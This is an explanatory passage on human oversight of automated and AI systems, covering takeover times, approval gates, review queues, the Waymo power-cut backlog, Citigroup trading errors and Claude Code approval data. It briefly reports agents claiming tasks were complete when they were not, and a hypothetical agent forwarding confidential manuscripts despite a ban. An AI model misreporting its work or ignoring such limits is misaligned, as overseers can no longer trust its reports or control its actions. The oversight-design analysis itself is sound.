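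Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured the delay between drivers taking physical control and becoming aware of the traffic. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. The times below are for people who had been playing Tetris on a tablet.

| Action after the takeover request | Time by which 90% had done it | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
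|---|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds | 100–133 metres |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds | 200–233 metres |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds | 233–267 metres |
| Checked the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds | 400–500 metres |

Many drivers therefore controlled the car for several seconds before checking the traffic behind them or their speed. Full understanding may take even longer, since a driver can glance at a mirror without understanding the traffic. The car stopped by itself if nobody took over within 10 seconds, as it did for some participants.

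The average also conceals how much individuals differ. The table compares the spread in three of these studies.

| Study | Average | Spread | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 520 test conditions | 2.72 seconds | Standard deviation of 1.45 seconds between conditions | 19.79 seconds, an average for one condition |
| Department for Transport, 97 people | 3.1–5.3 seconds, by activity and site | Standard deviation of 1.6–3.5 seconds within each group | 24.4 seconds |
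| Kuehn and colleagues, people playing Tetris | Not reported | 90% had switched off the automation within 7–8 seconds | More than 10 seconds for some participants |

Because Zhang and colleagues compared averages, their standard deviation understates the differences between individual drivers.

Most of these results come from simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from real roads. The cars had driver assistance that requires constant supervision, and drivers often took over without being asked. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off.

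Danger often increased after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. They calculated the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide if their speeds stayed the same. In 78.5 per cent of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Some of this is to be expected, since people take over when a situation is getting worse and brakes need time to work. But researchers who measure response time only until a person takes control leave out part of the delay before the action has an effect.

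### Why people outside the loop respond late

A driver who looks up from a game has to find out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving, which a driver who has been steering already roughly knows. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have not been controlling a system lose track of its state and respond less well when they have to take over. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes this problem and complacency as well-documented drawbacks of automation. In MAPE-K terms, the person has to update their knowledge before they can analyse the situation.

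Kuehn and colleagues could measure part of this effect because their experiment included a group that drove manually throughout and got a warning when the others got a takeover request. People who had been playing Tetris checked the mirror and speedometer up to 5 seconds later than the manual drivers. Those who had been monitoring the automated car with no other task also reacted later than the manual drivers, after drives of only about five minutes.

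The delay did not clearly cause harm. When a critical event came immediately after the request, the groups that had used automation braked as quickly as the manual drivers. They didn't follow other vehicles more closely, and they had collisions and critical situations about as often as the manual drivers. The heavily distracted drivers also drove somewhat more slowly after taking over. Being out of the loop seems to have delayed drivers' understanding of the traffic more than their reaction to an obvious danger.

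That distinction matters for an on-call operator, whose problem is often less obvious than a car braking ahead. By the time the operator responds, the manager may have made 30 adjustments. Current readings don't show which ones caused the problem and which ones the manager made to correct it. A short list of recent changes and the reasons for them would help the operator understand the problem faster. The Department for Transport and Kuehn and colleagues make similar recommendations for cars, which could tell drivers why they need to take over.

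Kuehn and colleagues mention early results from a later experiment, which suggest that drivers with nothing else to do can't stay alert through long automated drives. A second task might keep them alert, but it takes their attention off the road, and an absorbing task is harder to interrupt.

### Time required and time available

A person can prevent a particular harm only if:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time available

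The left-hand side is the time required, including the delay before the action takes effect. The time available ends when the harm can no longer be prevented. Both must be measured from the same moment. If the service has 8 minutes before serious harm and the alert goes out after 4, the operator has 4 minutes left.

Each side of the inequality can affect the other. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with more time to take over took an average of 1.35 seconds longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeovers improve when the time available exceeds the time a driver needs, but that far too much time can make them worse, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer.

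The prediction has to account for slow responses as well as typical ones. Wang and Zhou report that response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in the non-urgent takeovers Eriksson and Stanton studied in 2017. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton criticise designers for relying on mean or median values. Stanton also argued in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designs should accommodate the full range of response times.

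Suppose operators of a service have 8 minutes to respond to an incident before it causes serious harm. One operator always takes between 4 and 6 minutes, with an average of 5. Another takes 3 minutes in nine incidents out of ten and 23 minutes in the tenth, which also averages 5. The second operator is usually faster but responds too late in one incident out of ten, while the first always responds in time.

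Real response times usually vary continuously, with a long tail of slow cases. At one site in the British study, people reading a magazine took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3.39. A log-normal distribution, a standard curve for quantities with a long upper tail, has a median of 3.4 seconds when given this mean and standard deviation, close to the measured 3.5. By that curve, about 6 per cent of people would need more than the 10 seconds the rules allow, and allowing enough time for 99 per cent of them would take 17 seconds, about four times the average.

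Applying the same relative spread to an operator who needs 5 minutes on average gives the following results.

| Time available | Share of incidents in which the operator is too late |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 36% |
| 10 minutes | 9% |
| 20 minutes | 1% |

On-call operators could well take longer to respond than drivers. A driver is already in the car when the request comes, but an operator may be asleep or away from a computer, and may then need hours to diagnose the problem.

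Alerting a second operator can greatly reduce the risk of a late response. If either operator can act alone and their delays are independent, the chance that neither responds within 10 minutes is below 1 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a single operator. A second operator helps when the first is asleep or has no phone signal, but much less when both see the same misleading evidence, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they suspected an attack.

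## Approval gates: a person inside every cycle

Operators who respond to alerts can be too late because the loop keeps acting without them. A designer can prevent this by adding an approval gate, which puts a person in the loop.

### Gate, notification and review

An approval gate is a point between plan and execute where the loop holds a specific proposed action until a person answers, and acts only if the answer is yes. A notification also tells a person about an action, but the loop doesn't wait for an answer. After-the-fact review can lead to a repair or a better rule, but it comes too late to prevent the action under review.

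If the person falls asleep, a loop with an approval gate stops, while a loop with notifications or later review keeps running.

### The reviewer's pace becomes the loop's pace

The manager in the running example acts every 10 seconds, or 360 times an hour. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to check each action, less than the on-call operator's 5 minutes because the reviewer is already at the screen and only has to judge a proposal. If the manager waits for each answer before it takes its next reading, its period rises from 10 seconds to 70, and it completes about 51 actions an hour. If each request goes to the on-call operator instead, it completes fewer than 12 an hour.

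Extra reviewers can restore the number of actions, but each action still comes a minute late. Checking all 360 actions each hour takes 360 minutes of work, which would keep six reviewers constantly busy. The manager would also have to propose new actions while earlier ones awaited approval, so it could again order the same missing servers several times unless it kept count of its pending requests.

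Nobody can review continuously for long. A reviewer who is busy 80 per cent of the time checks 48 actions an hour, or about one in every seven or eight. Checking every action would take eight such reviewers at a time, or about 34 people working 40-hour weeks to cover day and night.

### Why queues grow before reviewers run out of time

Requests often arrive unevenly, and a reviewer can't save up a quiet quarter of an hour for a busy one. Queueing theory gives the average wait for a single reviewer when requests arrive at random and review times vary widely:

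average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

| Reviewer busy | Average wait before a one-minute review | Time to clear a backlog of 10 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 4 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 95% | 19 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's load from 80 to 95 per cent adds 9 reviews an hour but makes the average wait almost five times as long. If every review took exactly a minute, the waits would be half as long but would increase by the same factor. When requests arrive faster than the reviewer can answer them, the backlog keeps growing. A single reviewer who faced all 360 requests and never paused would be 300 behind after an hour, and the newest request would wait five hours.

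The order of the queue matters too. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading firm describes how, in May 2018, the firm had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff worked through the alerts in sequence because their screen didn't rank alerts by size or link related ones. They split the purchase and resubmitted 2 million shares in time, but noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction. The firm lost $2.7 million. Like approval requests, these alerts stayed in a queue until a person handled them.

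### When nobody answers in time

A designer can cap the wait with a timeout, but then has to choose what happens when it expires. Suppose a reviewer answers 48 of the manager's 360 requests an hour and the rest time out. If the default is to approve, 312 actions an hour go ahead without review, and the gate becomes a notification with a short period for objections. If the default is to reject, no action runs without a reviewer's approval, but the gate blocks 312 actions an hour, including orders for servers that the service needs. Either way, a log that records only "approved" or "rejected" doesn't show which requests timed out without review.

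A default of yes protects least when the queue is longest, and a faulty manager can lengthen the queue by itself by sending out many requests. A default of no is safe only if inaction is safe, which it usually is for a coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which an automatic check blocks risky actions and refers the matter to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user interface, the software ends the process instead.

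A request can also have no timeout, so the machine waits until a person answers. Waymo's driverless taxis worked this way when much of San Francisco lost power.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

Waymo's remote staff advise its cars but don't drive them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car's software sends a question when it is uncertain, a person answers, and the software can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

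Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also requests confirmation that it can proceed. It then waits until someone answers, according to the company's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026). That wait makes the request an approval gate, although Waymo calls the answer advice.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the backlog of requests added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

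Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That figure overstates the effect of the gate, because it includes stops caused by traffic jams and other drivers. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

The others could be serious. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and they held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case.

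The queueing formula assumes that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. A power cut makes many cars send the same request within the same hour, so a team that copes easily on an ordinary day can fall behind within minutes. A faster connection wouldn't have helped, since a signal from a car typically reaches the US centres in about 150 milliseconds. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment and was still using it with a much larger fleet. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

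Answering the requests in order might not have cleared the streets either. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult when the system treats every car's request as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. One decision about a region can then replace many decisions about individual junctions.

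Another risk in a surge is that remote staff will rush their answers. Every company that responded to Senator Markey's inquiry claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his report notes that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

### 711 warnings

People can also respond to an approval gate promptly without taking in what it shows. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the error screen by screen.

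The trader checked the order in a field that normally shows the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and gave no figure because prices were missing. Reading the list at two seconds a line would have taken about 24 minutes. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden.

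The trader clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

| Control | Who or what had to act | Effect on the mistaken orders |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that could be overridden | Trader | None |
| Final confirmation | Trader | None |
| Fixed limits on individual orders | Software | Stopped $248 billion |
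| Checks on entry to the trading system | Software | Stopped $7 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | Software | Suspended $163 billion |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | Staff | None before the trader cancelled |

The trader cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after the pop-up, after noticing an unexpected figure on another screen. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. Monitoring staff had received 284 alerts within six seconds but did not escalate them. A second team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

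The software performed better in this case, but software is not always more reliable. The limit on individual orders was $2 billion, which the Financial Conduct Authority considered too high to be effective. London also had no fixed limit on the total value of a basket. Such a limit would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and London added a $4 billion limit 11 days after the incident.

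The trader was also checking their own work. A colleague who hadn't typed the number and had no expectation of what it should be might have questioned it.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than trading systems do. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents.

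To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

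The testers were in an artificial environment where their own code was not at risk, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer approvals. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during the session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Many users remove the gate themselves. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to approve certain commands, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to let through practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. In August, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for most individual and team users, which took people out of most of these decisions.

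Experience changes how people supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also increased, from 5 per cent of the agent's turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). That is plausible, although not every interruption is oversight, since 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

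### Whether approving weakens the approver

Anthropic calls it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing an agent also makes people worse at overseeing it.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, so the user has to judge an agent's actions while it works. The user is also trying to get something done and has to follow a fast stream of plans, commands and results, so approval becomes a habit. The agent also takes over the work that kept the user's skills sharp, which makes the user less able to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The paper adds that training could create a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired users will reward confident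 summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and later agents will be harder to scrutinise.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The testers' decline from 17 to 5 per cent supports the claim about fatigue, but it happened within one session, so it doesn't show that skills fade over months. The rise in interruptions among experienced users is some evidence against a general loss of vigilance. The paper calls the training loop "potential".

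One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper's response is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. It adds that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Its recommendations for improving approval include limiting gates to consequential steps, reviewing a finished unit of work in one go, and giving reviewers breaks and rotation. Reviewers could also record their own view before they see the agent's.

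### What a 97 per cent approval rate can mean

A high approval rate may simply mean that the proposals are good. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The refusal rate depends on three quantities:

refusal rate = b × h + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the share of proposals that are bad, h is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer refuses, and f is the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses. Very different reviewers can all refuse 3 per cent:

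| Bad proposals (b) | Bad ones refused (h) | Good ones refused (f) | Bad actions that go ahead, per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 170 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 3% | 1 |

If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who catches every bad proposal has an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than one who catches none. The approval rate is therefore almost useless as a measure of attention when bad proposals are rare. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans is also a weak measure of attention, since people may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

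Planted errors measure h directly, as in Anthropic's experiment. An independent check of a random sample of approved actions estimates how many bad ones got through. If the proposals are good and reviewers are still reading them, the sample will contain few bad actions and reviewers will catch the planted errors. Reviewers who have stopped reading will miss the planted errors however good the ordinary proposals are.

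Review times offer weaker evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, or that take no longer when the actions are more complex. A skilled reviewer may also get faster, so these signs need to be checked against planted errors. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can wait before clicking.

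Measuring one reviewer's attention with planted errors takes time. If one in every 200 requests contains a planted error, a reviewer who handles 48 requests an hour would need about 83 hours to see 20 of them. Planting errors more often would shorten the measurement, but reviewers might then look harder than they normally do.

### Gates for rare, grave actions

Suppose one in 1,000 of the manager's actions is harmful and reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did. They would have to check about 7,350 actions to stop one harmful action, which would take roughly 123 hours at a minute per check. That much work is not worthwhile for a capacity change that the manager can reverse within minutes, but it could be worthwhile if the action would permanently delete every customer's records.

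One reviewer could also keep up without much delay if only irreversible actions needed approval. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the manager would produce about 3 requests an hour. The reviewer would be busy 5 per cent of the time, the average wait would be about 3 seconds, and the other 357 actions each hour would go ahead without delay. The 0.8 per cent figure is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and other systems do different work.

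Reviewers may not check requests carefully even when they receive few of them. Anthropic's testers approved five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions, and a reviewer who hasn't been following the system will need time to understand the request. The screen should therefore state the consequence first, such as "this deletes 40,000 customer records", instead of listing every rule the action triggered. Although the classifier had better results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

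The designer also has to decide which actions count as grave before anyone knows which ones will go wrong. At Citigroup, a single typed number turned a routine sale into a potential disaster, which a gate triggered by total value would have caught but one triggered by the type of action would have missed. Rare requests can also suddenly become common, as they did in San Francisco, so the designer has to plan how the gate will handle a surge. The designer also has to set limits that software can enforce for actions that never reach a reviewer.

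## Goals and limits set in advance

If a reviewer approves only 3 of the manager's 360 actions an hour, the other 357 depend on what people decided beforehand. The people who make those decisions are over the loop. They write the setpoints, policies, envelope and escalation conditions into the knowledge base. The envelope is the range of states or actions within which the loop may act without human approval.

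A person can be on the loop even when the loop is far too fast to watch. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can correct the braking while it happens, but someone can change its sensitivity or trigger distance in advance. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight and count it as being on the loop only if people can see how the system behaves in service and revise the settings, since a setting that nobody can revisit is ordinary design.

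### Goal, limit and escalation condition

Software for managing servers already separates goals from limits. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes a loop that periodically adjusts the number of running copies of a program so that a measure such as average processor use matches a target. Whoever configures the loop must also set a maximum number of copies, according to OKD's *horizontalpodautoscaler autoscaling v2*.

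Suppose the online service normally needs about 100 servers. Its operator might write the following:

| | Example | What happens when a reading crosses the value |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A response time of 200 milliseconds | The manager adds or removes servers |
| Limit | Between 60 and 200 servers, with at most 10 added per minute | The manager goes no further |
| Escalation condition | The service reaches 150 servers | The operator decides whether to raise the limit, change the goal or look for a fault |

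When the goal and the limit conflict, the limit must take priority. At 200 servers the manager stops adding capacity even if pages are still slow, and without an escalation condition nobody learns that it can no longer meet its goal. If a designer instead writes the limit as another goal, for example by weighting cost heavily in a utility function, the manager can exceed 200 servers whenever the gain in speed outweighs the added cost.

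The escalation condition has to leave the operator enough time:

escalation threshold = limit − fastest growth × time required

If the service grows by 10 servers a minute and the operator needs 5 minutes, the threshold is 200 − 50 = 150. But an operator who averages 5 minutes may well take more than 10 minutes in about one incident in eleven. Allowing 10 minutes would lower the threshold to 100, the service's normal size, and the alert would go off on ordinary days. Cutting the permitted growth to 4 servers a minute would give the operator 10 minutes with a threshold of 160, but the manager would respond more slowly to a real surge.

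### The secretary agent

Servers are easy to count, but an agent that answers letters has no such obvious quantity to limit. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use the example of a research-group leader whose AI agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests. It handles dozens of items an hour. They argue that reacting to what such an agent does, either action by action or in periodic reviews, is not enough:

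1. The harm may not be visible in any single action. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings for good reasons, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them, and the group leader considers supervising students one of her main duties.
2. Checking every action would cost most of what the agent saves. At 30 items an hour and a minute for each, she would spend half her time checking, and each refusal would still look reasonable.
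3. Checking the overall pattern afterwards is too late. The agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time because it was relevant to the conversation, and by the time she notices, the confidential work is in circulation.
4. Any review needs a standard to judge the pattern against, and the agent can follow that standard only if it exists before the agent acts.

The objection to later review is stronger for the manuscript than for the meetings, because a student who misses a meeting can usually have one the next week, but nobody can take back a manuscript that others have read.

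Baum and colleagues describe the underlying problem in terms of near and distant reasons. A full calendar is a near reason to decline a meeting, while a commitment to mentoring is a distant reason that affects hundreds of decisions. They borrow an example from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in which a self-driving car responds correctly to every junction and pedestrian but ignores the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. In their sense, a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change its behavior.

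A human secretary would pick up the distant reasons through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues think neither is reliable with an AI agent, so the group leader has to write her reasons down. They may overstate the contrast, since a language model's training covers a good deal of what supervisors owe their students. But it doesn't cover how this group leader ranks a student against a journalist.

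### What the group leader writes down

Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, shown here with example entries for the secretary agent.

| Content | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which purpose has priority | Answer routine mail and keep two afternoons free for research |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, data and people are in or out of scope | Never send unpublished manuscripts outside the group |
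| Considerations | Values and commitments for cases that the rules don't settle | Supervision usually matters more than press enquiries |
| Escalation triggers | When to hand a decision to a person | Ask before declining a second student in one week |

Purposes, boundaries and triggers correspond to the goal, limit and escalation condition of the online service. Considerations allow for exceptions, such as a journalist who turns out to be an old collaborator. They have no counterpart in the online service, because the manager never has to interpret anything.

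The group leader can draw some goals and limits from her employer's confidentiality rules and her duties to students as their supervisor. But her roles can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to a funder, and she may not realise that she has to choose between them until she sees what the agent did.

The document also needs a mechanism that makes it affect the agent, because otherwise it only records what the group leader wanted. Developers can train the agent to respond to reasons of this kind, build restrictions into its decision process, or surround it with software that blocks actions and calls a person.

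### Specification, action and inspection

The group leader will leave things out of her first agenda, so Baum and colleagues propose a repeating cycle. In the specification phase, she writes the agenda, perhaps testing a draft on simulated messages. The agent then acts. In the inspection phase, she compares the record of its actions with the agenda and with what she would have wanted, and revises the agenda for the next round.

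Inspection can reveal expectations she had never stated, such as giving students priority. It can also reveal cases where the agent had to choose between two considerations she had not ranked. It also gives people affected by the agent a chance to object.

The cycle runs at several speeds. The agent may flag an action during a session, and the group leader may review its work at the end of the day. She may also study longer patterns every few months or rewrite the whole agenda when her job changes. Baum and colleagues require revisions to take effect soon enough that the next inspection covers actions taken under them. Otherwise she would judge her new rule by last week's refusals, which were made under the old one, conclude that it had failed and tighten it again, the same mistake that led the manager to order 60 servers instead of 10.

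They identify four ways in which the cycle can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with the secretary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | It doesn't mention students |
| Translation | The software can't turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | "Usually give students priority" becomes "never decline a student" |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't follow the agenda while acting | It forwards a manuscript despite the ban |
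| Inspection | Nobody compares the record with the agenda, or the record is unreadable | The refusals go unnoticed for a term |

Writing goals and limits more carefully helps with a specification failure, but it does not stop an agent from ignoring a clear ban. That problem is mainly for the supplier to fix.

Baum and colleagues give a philosophical account for one person supervising one or more agents, and it includes no experiment. For evidence on compliance, they cite tests of live agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task complete when it wasn't. They conclude that present systems probably don't meet the account's requirements, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until systems do.

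### Five positions in grid dispatch

Power-grid dispatch involves the same choice about where to place a person, with much harder deadlines. Dispatchers decide which generators to run and in what order to operate switches. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for giving an AI agent much of this work. The agent would define the scheduling problem, call conventional software to solve it and turn the solution into switching orders. It would stay out of the fastest loops, such as equipment protection and primary frequency control, where engineers need predictable behaviour they can test in advance.

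The framework has five modes, which differ in what the agent's output can change before a person intervenes.

| Mode | What the person does | Time scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Reads the findings of an agent that takes no outside action | Any | None given |
| Advisory | Checks every cycle | Hours to days | Plans for the next day, maintenance outages |
| Approval | Checks selected segments of the work | Minutes to hours | Rescheduling during the day |
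| Envelope | Sets a range and takes over when the system leaves it | Seconds to minutes | Voltage control, energy storage |
| Negotiation | Audits commitments afterwards | The settlement cycle, when the parties' accounts fall due | Combining many small producers into one "virtual power plant" |

The choice between advisory, approval and envelope modes depends on how much information from different parts of the system a decision needs, how hard it would be to physically undo an error, and how much time a person has to react. Rescheduling during the day runs on a 15-minute cycle. In advisory mode, a dispatcher would have to understand a complete new plan and act on it within each cycle. In envelope mode, the agent might decide who has authority over what. Approval mode falls between the two, and the next cycle can partly correct an error.

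The reasoning is less convincing for negotiation. Zhang and colleagues argue that a signed commitment can't be withdrawn, so people can only audit it later. But a person could approve a contract before the agent signs it, and irreversibility is usually a reason to require that. Their framework also includes a quota on commitments and a ledger that prevents the agent from promising the same reserve twice, and these limits would protect the grid better than the audit.

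They also want the envelope to cover the intermediate states on the way to a result. A series of switching operations can pass through an unsafe state before ending in a safe one. Similarly, a manager that replaces 100 servers might finish with 100 running, but customers will notice if only 40 are running halfway through.

The agent's degree of autonomy is a setting in this framework, like the setting on a protective relay. Engineers would retest it whenever the agent's memory or tools change, and would raise it only on evidence from rare conditions, because thousands of uneventful hours reveal little about an emergency. At the two highest levels, the operator also has to run regular drills in which staff withdraw the agent and the operator measures whether the people on duty can take over within the original time scale. For the 15-minute cycle, they would have to produce a workable schedule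 in 15 minutes. The drills are necessary because staff can lose this skill without any change in the agent's performance figures. The highest level requires drills across rare conditions, since a drill on a quiet afternoon would be weak evidence.

A-CPES is a proposal that has not been tested in the field. The few prototypes of such agents run on simulators, and Zhang and colleagues present their eight failure modes as predictions.

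### A wrong goal, faithfully pursued

Kephart and Chess warned in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that automation magnifies any error in its goals. They added that such errors are hard to trace because a policy affects the system only indirectly, through many smaller decisions. Automation also magnifies any change an attacker makes to a high-level policy.

Suppose the operator types 20 milliseconds instead of 200. The service can't respond that fast, so the manager adds 10 servers a minute. After 5 minutes it reaches 150 servers and the operator gets an alert. At 10 minutes the operator's correction takes effect, just as the manager reaches the limit of 200 servers. The company has paid for some unnecessary servers.

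Typing 2,000 instead of 200 is worse. The manager removes servers until pages take 2 seconds to load or only 60 servers are left. Customers wait, but the manager records the goal as met, and no alert goes out because the only escalation condition is about too many servers. To catch this mistake, an escalation condition has to be based on a measure of harm that is independent of the goal, such as the number of customers who leave before a page loads.

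Kephart and Chess asked designers to help people specify goals correctly and to make systems behave reasonably when people fail to. For the second task, they proposed extra checks on any goal that is inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible with the available resources. Requiring a second person to confirm any tenfold change would stop both typing errors, but not a plausible goal that is wrong, such as a response-time target that the manager can meet by dropping the slowest requests. Trying the goal in a simulation first, as Baum and colleagues suggest for draft agendas, is more likely to expose that kind of mistake.

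### Harm that builds up inside the envelope

A loop can cause serious harm while staying within its envelope, as the secretary agent does with its refusals. One remedy is to limit the total across actions as well as each action.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter for engineers who run online services, does this with an error budget, which is the share of requests that may fail over a period. If the target is 99.9 per cent success over 30 days, the budget is 0.1 per cent of requests. Google recommends three starting rules:

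| Share of the 30-day budget used | Period | Average error rate that triggers the rule | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 1.44% | Call an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 0.6% | Call an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 0.1% | Open a ticket for the next working day |

Suppose a faulty update makes 0.2 per cent of requests fail. The two shorter rules never trigger, but the three-day rule triggers after 36 hours, when the fault has used 10 per cent of the budget. The rest would last another 13 and a half days. In a total outage, the one-hour rule triggers after 52 seconds, and the budget lasts 43 minutes. An operator who takes 5 minutes to respond can act on either fault before the budget runs out.

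Some availability targets are too strict for a person to respond to an outage in time. At 99.999 per cent, a total outage uses up the month's error budget in 26 seconds. Google advises making a total outage very unlikely, for instance by releasing each change to 1 per cent of users first. The same fault then takes 43 minutes to use up the budget.

A budget works only for a harm that somebody has thought to count. The group leader could set one for declined students, but only after realising that students were at risk. Baum and colleagues accept that the first pattern of unforeseen harm may get through, and rely on inspection to turn it into a new rule. They also concede that luck plays a part, since even a careful agenda may not cover what turns out to matter.

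### A loop that rewrites its own knowledge

So far, only people have changed the goals and limits. Many AI agents save lessons from past tasks and use them later, so their knowledge can change between reviews.

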